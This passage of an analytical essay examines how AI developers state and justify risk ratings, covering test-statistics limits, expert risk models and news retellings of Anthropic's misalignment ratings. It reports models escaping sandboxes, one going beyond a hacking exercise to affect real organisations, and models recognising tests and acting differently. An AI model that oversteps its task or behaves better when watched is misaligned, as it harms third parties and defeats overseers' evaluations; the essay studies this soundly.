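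Anthropic also revised one of its ratings within six months. In its August report, it raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low in high-stakes settings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can tell that the estimated risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. Another Anthropic risk assessment gave a rating of "very low, but higher than for" earlier models.

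The August report also disclosed a gap in the safeguards behind the rating for known weapons. Anthropic's models have filters, called classifiers, that are meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The February report had listed real-time classifiers among the protections for Anthropic's most capable models, with manual vetting for exempt users.

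The users were contractors, not the general public, and the number of exchanges is not evidence that anyone sought or obtained dangerous help. But Anthropic gave the February rating while one of its main defences was missing from part of the system, just as the return period for New Orleans was based on walls at their full design height. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described.

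### Numbers that xAI and Anthropic withdrew

In December 2025, xAI's framework had two numerical limits, which the company called risk acceptance criteria. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

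Someone with access to the tests could have checked both limits, but neither capped the probability of a disaster. The 1-in-20 rate was the chance that the model would answer a dangerous question when asked, and a person who is refused can ask again. It resembles the chance that a levee fails at a given water level, P(F | h), except that answering a question is only one step towards an attack. The limit on dishonesty was very loose, since a model could have lied in 49 per cent of the tests and still met it.

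In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch pointed out that xAI had not specified whether its limit on the answer rate applied to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model might refuse almost every plainly worded request and still answer many disguised ones, so the answer rate depends on which requests are counted.

xAI's new framework, effective from 30 June (xAI, 2026), drops both numbers, including the 1-in-20 limit. In December the company had planned to add more thresholds based on other tests. It now promises to apply acceptance criteria with a "margin of security", but gives no figure for the criteria or the margin. It also says it will review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but lists no tiers. The passage containing that phrase is almost word for word the same as one in OpenAI's May framework, which does list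 tiers.

In the new version, xAI does not explain the change. A company can have good reasons to drop a test limit, for instance if the test has become too easy or no longer resembles what attackers do. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI dropped the limits for such a reason or because they had become inconvenient.

Anthropic did explain a similar decision. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before larger models reached a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate informally how further development would affect a model's abilities. This made the policy less exact, but Anthropic no longer promised a margin it could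 not measure. The Corps had kept its 200-year figure when it was in a similar position in the 1990s.

### Scores for twelve companies' frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), a study for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the process. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

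Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. These percentages measure how fully each company's published text meets the criteria, not the chance of an accident. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues define risk tolerance as the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on the criteria for it. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition, in numbers or in words. Even combining the best practices of all twelve companies would earn only 39 per cent in the wider category of risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the study's four categories, compared with 75 per cent for governance. Stelling and colleagues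 suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

Under the scheme behind these criteria, a company first states its risk tolerance and then sets pairs of thresholds. If a measure of danger, such as a score on a weapons test, reaches the first threshold in a pair, a measure of the safeguards must reach the second. The company should use a model of how harm could occur to show why safeguards at that level keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. If it cannot reach the required level, it should pause development or deployment. xAI's 1-in-20 limit was a target for a safeguard, but xAI had stated no risk tolerance against which to judge whether 1 in 20 was strict enough.

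The study has limits, several of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and they scored whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. Scoring also required judgement. Their benchmark came from earlier work by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and others. The companies had not agreed to be measured against it. Stelling and colleagues also think low scores may be natural in such a young field. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on these judgements than the overall ranking does, because anyone can check whether a framework states a limit.

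All four 2026 documents are newer than the study, so its scores do not apply to them directly. They show little sign of improvement on risk tolerance, since none has a numerical limit and xAI has removed the test limits it had.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that several companies measured their risk against competitors'. Anthropic's policy has since moved in the same direction, but the company gave a reason. Until February 2026, it was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision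 to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

### What the European Union and California require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets certain criteria.

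OpenAI and xAI both drew on the Code for their 2026 frameworks, which describe much the same process. The company identifies a risk, models how it could cause harm, and estimates its probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, before releasing the model. Neither company publishes a probability or a numerical limit. Judging by these two documents, the Code requires companies to estimate risk and to have criteria for accepting it, but the companies do not expect to have to publish either as a number. The AI Office may receive more detail than the public does.

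SB 53 sets how large a catastrophe must be but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". According to Stelling and colleagues, the law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. Each company therefore chooses its own test for acceptable risk. The law also restricts misleading statements and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

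The threat of a fine gives companies some reason to promise an "acceptable" level of risk rather than, say, a measured rate below 1 in 20, because it would be much harder to prove that they had broken the vaguer promise.

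## What evidence can support a small stated probability for an AI system

The easiest evidence for a company to collect for a yearly probability of disaster is a test result, such as the share of dangerous questions that a model answers. But that is a rate per question, and the risk in a year also depends on how many such questions people ask.

### From a rate per query to events per year

The flood formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer in n independent queries, where p is the chance that a single query produces one. If p is 1 in 20, the limit xAI once set for restricted questions, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. After 100 attempts the chance is 99.4 per cent.

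This depends on the attempts being independent. If a model always answers 5 per cent of questions and always refuses the rest, its average is still 1 in 20, but repeating a refused question never gets an answer. Real models usually fall between these two cases, because they choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran the same prompts 100 times each under fixed settings. Every model failed some of the time, and three or fewer tries per prompt could easily have missed these failures.

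Even a very small rate of harmful answers matters when many people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million rate would mean about 1,000 harmful answers a day, or 365,000 a year.

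Few of those answers would lead to a disaster, because an answer is only one step towards an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one harmful answer in ten million leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people. With 365,000 harmful answers a year, the chance of such an attack is about 3.6 per cent a year, or once in 27 years on average. The example limit from Buhl and colleagues, one in ten million a year, is several hundred thousand times stricter. A developer can measure the rate of harmful answers in a laboratory, but not the fraction of them that would lead to an attack.

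### What a clean test run can establish

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 200 takes 598 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If the test plan allows one failure, supporting the 1-in-200 claim takes about 950 trials.

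The bound means that a model with a failure rate of at least 1 in 200 would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 598 tests. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be far lower or even zero.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight published sets of AI tests. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. The largest set had 2,100 items, enough for a bound of 1 in 701. Kaur also calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every test:

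| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 10,000 queries would probably get a perfect score on AdvBench. It would fail 100,000 times a day if it received a billion queries a day.

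Kaur does not dismiss such tests. A run of 520 queries without a failure raises the odds that a model fails once in 200 queries rather than once in 100 by a factor of about 14. But it raises the odds of 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3.

A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide stronger evidence than a larger test. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a team of expert attackers would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. One failure by the team multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Matching that with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean results when the failure rate in question is 1 in 1,000. But if the team would also break a safe model 85 per cent of the time, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. To find out how good the attackers are, testers have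 to try the same attack on a model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results.

### The limits that software engineers found in 1993

Aviation engineers had met the same problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run, on average, for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and testers would need more than one failure for a good estimate.

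Butler and Finelli found no shortcut that solved this problem. Engineers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability, but for one program in their data, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years. Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine their outputs by voting. This would work very well if the versions failed independently, but there was no way to establish that they did.

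Programs written by different teams often do not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. An AI company that uses one model to check another may have the same problem if both models tend to misjudge the same requests.

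Littlewood and Strigini also asked how far a clean record can be extended into the future. For an observer with no other evidence, they derived

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours there is a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000, and a 99 per cent chance of another ten. If we count queries instead of hours, a model with a million clean queries has an even chance of getting through the next million, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through the next billion.

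An observer with good reasons to trust the system can be more confident than this. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must have more or less believed it beforehand. The developer's record gives only limited support. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe products in a row, the chance that the next is unsafe would therefore be 1 in 12. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each AI model can do things that earlier models could not.

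A good record combined with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but they judged that the improvement would not be dramatic.

### What has been argued since

Both 1993 papers were about proving that software is reliable, and neither showed that reliable software is impossible. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but process them quickly in tests. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test can be finished in 16 days.

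AI models partly fit this exception, since a company can run thousands of copies at once and so can feasibly test a model on three million queries. But a popular model receives far more than three million queries a day.

By 2011, faster computers had already made large simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short review of the debate, that this shifted doubt to other questions, such as whether the method of judging each result is trustworthy. For AI, that method is often another model. If that model misses half of all harmful answers, 598 trials with no detected failures show a failure rate below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 200.

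In the review, Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper, which other writers had cited as evidence that nobody could support a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They replied that they had never set a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respected rejected probabilities for design faults altogether, seeing them as a temptation to self-delusion. Others argued that regulators were right to certify aircraft software without demonstrating a failure probability of one in a billion, since nobody could demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both, arguing that if an analysis shows little reason for confidence in a system, that is useful to know before anyone relies on it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*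 reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Jones and colleagues tried to get more information from a small test by measuring the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, rather than only whether it did. That probability can be well above zero even when the model refuses. They took the ten queries with the highest probabilities, fitted a line showing how the worst case grows with the number of queries, and extended it. When they forecast the risk for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

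That is impressive for so small a sample, but a factor of ten is the difference between a 20-year and a 200-year storm. The forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test used, far short of a billion. Like the Corps' storm curve, the line is least certain where it extends furthest past the data. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones.

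### Why test results may not carry over to real use

Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate, because testers want to imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. It is harder to tell whether the prompts resemble real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of such attacks.

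Running more tests does not help if the tests don't represent real use. Suppose 1 per cent of real queries use a disguise that the testers never thought of, and the model fails on a tenth of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if it has passed ten million tests that did not include the disguise. Once an attacker finds a disguise that works, other people can copy it, so the share of queries that use it may grow.

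Linked failures are a second problem. Test designers often write one request and then produce many variations, which a model tends to pass or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of variations in each group and ρ, the correlation, measures how closely their results go together. With 25 variations and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A clean run of 520 prompts is then worth about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 174 to roughly 1 in 50. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, but linked tests always make a clean run easier to achieve.

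A failure rate also depends on what the testers count. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which listed four failures among 328 prompts. The testers had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report did not say how many of those were harmful. Users receive answers, so the rate per answer is what matters to them, but readers cannot calculate it from the published figures.

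*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conditions under which an assessor who doubts that tests are independent can still reach nearly the same confidence as one who assumes independence. But in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor whose other evidence is weak may become less confident as clean results accumulate, because a very long clean run is also what one would see if each test merely repeated the last.

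The system may change after the test. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications use a model owned by another company, which can update it without the application owner's agreement. Users may also find new abilities in it or give it new tools after release. Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in a safety case to continuing measurements, so that a change in the model prompts a new assessment. Finally, a model that detects signs that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

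### Risk models built from expert estimates

No test of a model can measure how many criminals will use it or how much damage they will do. Analysts ask experts to estimate these quantities, and often combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend these networks for setting limits on cyber risk because they can combine different kinds of evidence, show uncertainty and take in new information.

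The most detailed example so far is from SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack with the same basic formula:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose a hundred attackers each make ten attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI increases each of the four quantities by half, the total rises to about $51 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so if every estimate is half what it should be, the total is one-sixteenth of the correct figure.

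Murray and colleagues recruited nine cybersecurity experts for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which corresponded to increasingly hard tasks from two sets of hacking tests. The experts gave a best guess, a range and their reasons, discussed one another's answers, and then revised their own. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

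This takes weeks or months, so the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the researchers combined the estimates, the humans' figure for how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

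The best AI of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the damage in the other two, which the researchers attributed partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than those used for attacks without AI. They advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

I would not dismiss the exercise on that account.

Writing down every estimate lets experts see where they disagree, which is hard to do with a rating of "low". But a model that multiplies separate estimates can miss the links between them. For example, a profitable attack attracts more criminals, and heavy losses lead businesses to improve their defences.

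The estimates also become outdated quickly. As of October 2025, the best AI in the study could complete 55 per cent of the tasks in one set of tests and 12.5 per cent in the other. Less than a year later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### How confident to be in the claim

Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini said that if they rewrote their paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence. Nobody knows for certain that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, so they recommend stating the claim together with how sure the assessor is of it. The same evidence can support several such pairs. From 598 clean trials, a company could claim a failure rate below

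- 1 in 863, with 50 per cent confidence
- 1 in 200, with 95 per cent confidence
- 1 in 130, with 99 per cent confidence.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Kaur works through a case in which releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. The evidence then has to raise the odds that the model is safe from 1:1 to 100:1. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 tests on average and a safe one half as often, this takes 915 tests without a failure. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000 and the safe rate is again half that, it takes about 92,000.

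An assessor's starting beliefs are hard to justify in detail, which weakens this kind of calculation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving vehicles, uses a method in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation makes the remaining assumptions as unfavourable to the system as possible. Earlier versions of the method covered only tests without failures, and the study extends it to systems that sometimes fail, as AI systems do.

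Safety cases for AI also contain arguments that are hard to express as numbers, such as an explanation of why a safeguard should work. Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if it claims more confidence than all its evidence together supports, but is not sure the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with judgement.

### Allowing for a mistaken analysis

Even a careful calculation can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's probability of disaster holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the disaster, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one, the full probability is

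P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at 0.5 per cent a year. There is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong, in which case the true figure is 5 per cent. Then

P(X) = 0.005 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045 + 0.005 = 0.0095

The chance is 0.95 per cent, or about 1 in 105, which is nearly twice the stated 1 in 200. More than half of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

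A flawed analysis is flawed every year, so the chance of disaster over several years must be calculated separately for a right and a wrong analysis, then averaged. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 14.0 per cent if the analysis is right and 78.5 per cent if it is wrong. Weighting these by 90 and 10 per cent gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent.

The effect is much larger when the stated probability is tiny. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Under the illustrative AI limit of one in ten million a year, if a flawed safety case would leave a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of a flaw has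 to be below 1 in 10,000.

Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, but they also examine a safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York. That analysis, which had about 30 steps, put the risk of creating a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. After the Brookhaven collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be.

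When the stated risk is one in a billion, a mistake probably means that the true risk is higher, because almost any other value would be. Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake in an ordinary probability could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than stated. If the stated figure is 0.5 per cent, for example, the true figure might well be 0.1 per cent.

A harder problem is that both new quantities, the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster if a flaw exists, are largely guesswork. So the formula is better for checking whether a very small probability is believable than for calculating a precise replacement.

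Independent arguments can reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion. A later analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole used three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. A safety case for an AI model could likewise argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability and, separately, that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. If each argument has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. If both depend on the same flawed tests, that chance could be close to 10 per cent.

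## Whether AI safety claims invite the same misreading

Most people will never read a safety case or work out the chance that it contains a mistake. They are more likely to hear its conclusion in a word or two, such as Anthropic's rating of a risk as "low", much as people in New Orleans heard about a 200-year storm. The argument that AI safety claims invite the same misreading has four premises:

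1. The claim covers a bounded condition, not all harm.
2. Its conditions drop out as people retell it.
3. People rely on the shortened claim.
4. Their reliance makes the loss larger if the claim is wrong.

The argument needs all four, and the history of levees can't prove any of them for AI. AI safety claims clearly apply only under limited conditions, and some of those conditions are left out when people repeat the claims. There is much less evidence that people rely on the shortened versions.

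### What a "low" rating covers

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version anyone can use, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields. Anthropic rated the high-stakes risk from misalignment as low.

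That rating covers harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions, not harm from a criminal who uses Mythos to break into a hospital's network. Shortening the rating to "Mythos 5.2 is low-risk" would extend the claim to misuse, which is the reason Anthropic keeps that version from general release.

The rating also covers only very large harms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran the earlier Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). More incidents of that size would not contradict a low rating for catastrophes, but they would be a reason to doubt it.

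Anthropic's August risk report supports its misalignment rating with eight claims, most of them worded as verbal probabilities. One is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that, if it exists, the company's defences are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misaligned in this way would certainly try to cause one. A reader could reasonably take "very unlikely" as 1 in 1,000 and "somewhat likely" as 70 per cent, which gives a 0.03 per cent chance of catastrophe (0.001 × 0.3). It would also be reasonable to take them as 1 in 20 and 60 per cent, which gives 2 per cent, nearly seventy times as much.

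In one respect this rating is better than the New Orleans return period, because Anthropic at least tries to account for defences that fail.

Capability thresholds fit the comparison less well, because announcing that a model has crossed one is a warning rather than a promise of protection. But a finding that a model is still below a threshold is more reassuring, and the company usually makes that finding itself.

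The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed one such finding for Mythos 5.2. He reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. One condition in Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a twofold speedup. When an estimate is that close to the required speedup, a yes-or-no answer omits most of what a reader would want to know.

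### How the Mythos 5.2 rating was retold

The November rating was the latest in a series. Anthropic publishes a long system card with each model, and uses it to update the assessment in its most recent risk report instead of repeating the whole argument.

In June, the body of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rated the risk from misalignment as "very low", but the summary rated it as "low" for 16 days before the company corrected it. The error made the risk sound greater than Anthropic had judged it to be, so summaries do not always err towards reassurance. It also shows how easily one verbal rating can replace another when there is no number to make the mistake obvious.

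Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to low in August. On 1 September, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 called the risk "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, the summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 stated that the risk "remains" low and referred readers to the August report.

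By November, Anthropic was again using the word "remain", at least according to the paraphrase in TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a page in a software directory. The word was accurate, since the rating had not changed since August. But a reader who first saw it in November would think the risk had been steady, when Anthropic had raised its estimate three months earlier. Anthropic's own summaries had begun to omit the rise and its cause before journalists retold anything.

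The August report also listed four limitations:

- Models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.
- They might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

At least two of these mattered more by November. In its summary of a pre-release evaluation, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Mythos 5.2 also seemed more aware of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Anthropic found such cases in 43 per cent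 of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to tell how far good test results support a low rating.

The news coverage of the launch varied a good deal:

- TrustList kept the scope of the rating, high-stakes risks from misalignment, and told buyers that it was the company's own assessment. It also advised them to read the system card.
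- Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported the low rating together with Anthropic's warning that the model's suspicion of tests makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.
- Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, put a test result in the headline. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to contain a model. The words "in controlled tests" appear only in the description under the headline.
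- Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, opened with three summary points, on improvements, speed and price, and access. None mentions the risk rating, though the article does recall that earlier models had gone "rogue in testing".

The specialist coverage kept the main conditions, and the best of it kept the condition most important for interpreting the tests. Headlines have room for very few conditions, and many people read only the headline.

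Coverage of the August rise had varied in a similar way. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gave the scope, the change from "very low" and the reason. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's article, tied the rise to "smaller hazards", such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, although Anthropic had raised its rating for catastrophic harm. A reader of that summary would learn that a risk had gone up but would badly underestimate how severe the harm in question was.

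METR's two outside checks could also be mistaken for independent confirmation that the November rating was right. Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, but they called their review "relatively lightweight" and said they had worked only from the report itself (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's later evaluation of Mythos 5.2 concerned the model's ability to do AI research.

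The best reply to the worry about lost conditions is that companies often hedge. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with taking care in many places to describe aligned behaviour without claiming that the model itself is aligned, though he finds it less careful elsewhere. In April's risk assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes that rating in full. The qualification was in the same sentence as the rating, so it was hard to quote one without the other.

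Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June launch page, introduces Fable 5 in its first sentence as a model "that we've made safe for general use". Two paragraphs later, the company explains that without safeguards people could use the model's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage. Anyone who quotes the first sentence without the later explanation passes on something close to a guarantee. General Strock's "99.5 percent" circulated in the same way, without the words "in any year".

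### Who relies on the short version

For floods, researchers have asked householders what they understood. No well-known study has asked members of the public or officials to read an AI safety rating such as "low" and explain what they took it to mean. In *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, Samadi (2026) follows safety claims from company frameworks into public documents and argues that a reader of a system card may see the outcome without all the steps that led to it. Samadi analyses documents, so the paper can't show how anyone read them.

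Heavy use of a model is weak evidence that people rely on a claim about its safety. Most people probably choose a chatbot because it is useful, and would choose it even if they had never heard of a risk rating. Living in New Orleans was likewise weak evidence that people relied on the levees, because they had many other reasons to live there.

The available evidence suggests that officials don't simply trust safety claims. Gangwar notes that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models, so at least one government was willing to act against a model whose maker had called it safe for general use. But we can't tell from one case how officials usually behave, and the officials involved may have had information that the public lacked.

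The clearest example of reliance comes from Anthropic itself. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied on the company's assessment that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk, reasoning that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general risk rating from very low to low. The comparison may still have been sound, but it could show only that Opus 5 was about as safe as Fable 5, and Anthropic had become less sure how safe Fable 5 was.

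A rating that later documents cite can also become outdated. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, and argues that even a month is a long gap at the present pace of development. By the launch of Mythos 5.2, the gap was almost four months, though Anthropic reconsiders the assessment with each new model.

### What reliance does to the loss

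When people rely on a levee, they build more houses behind it, which increases the loss if the area floods. The equivalent with AI is giving a model more work and more access, and checking its actions less often.

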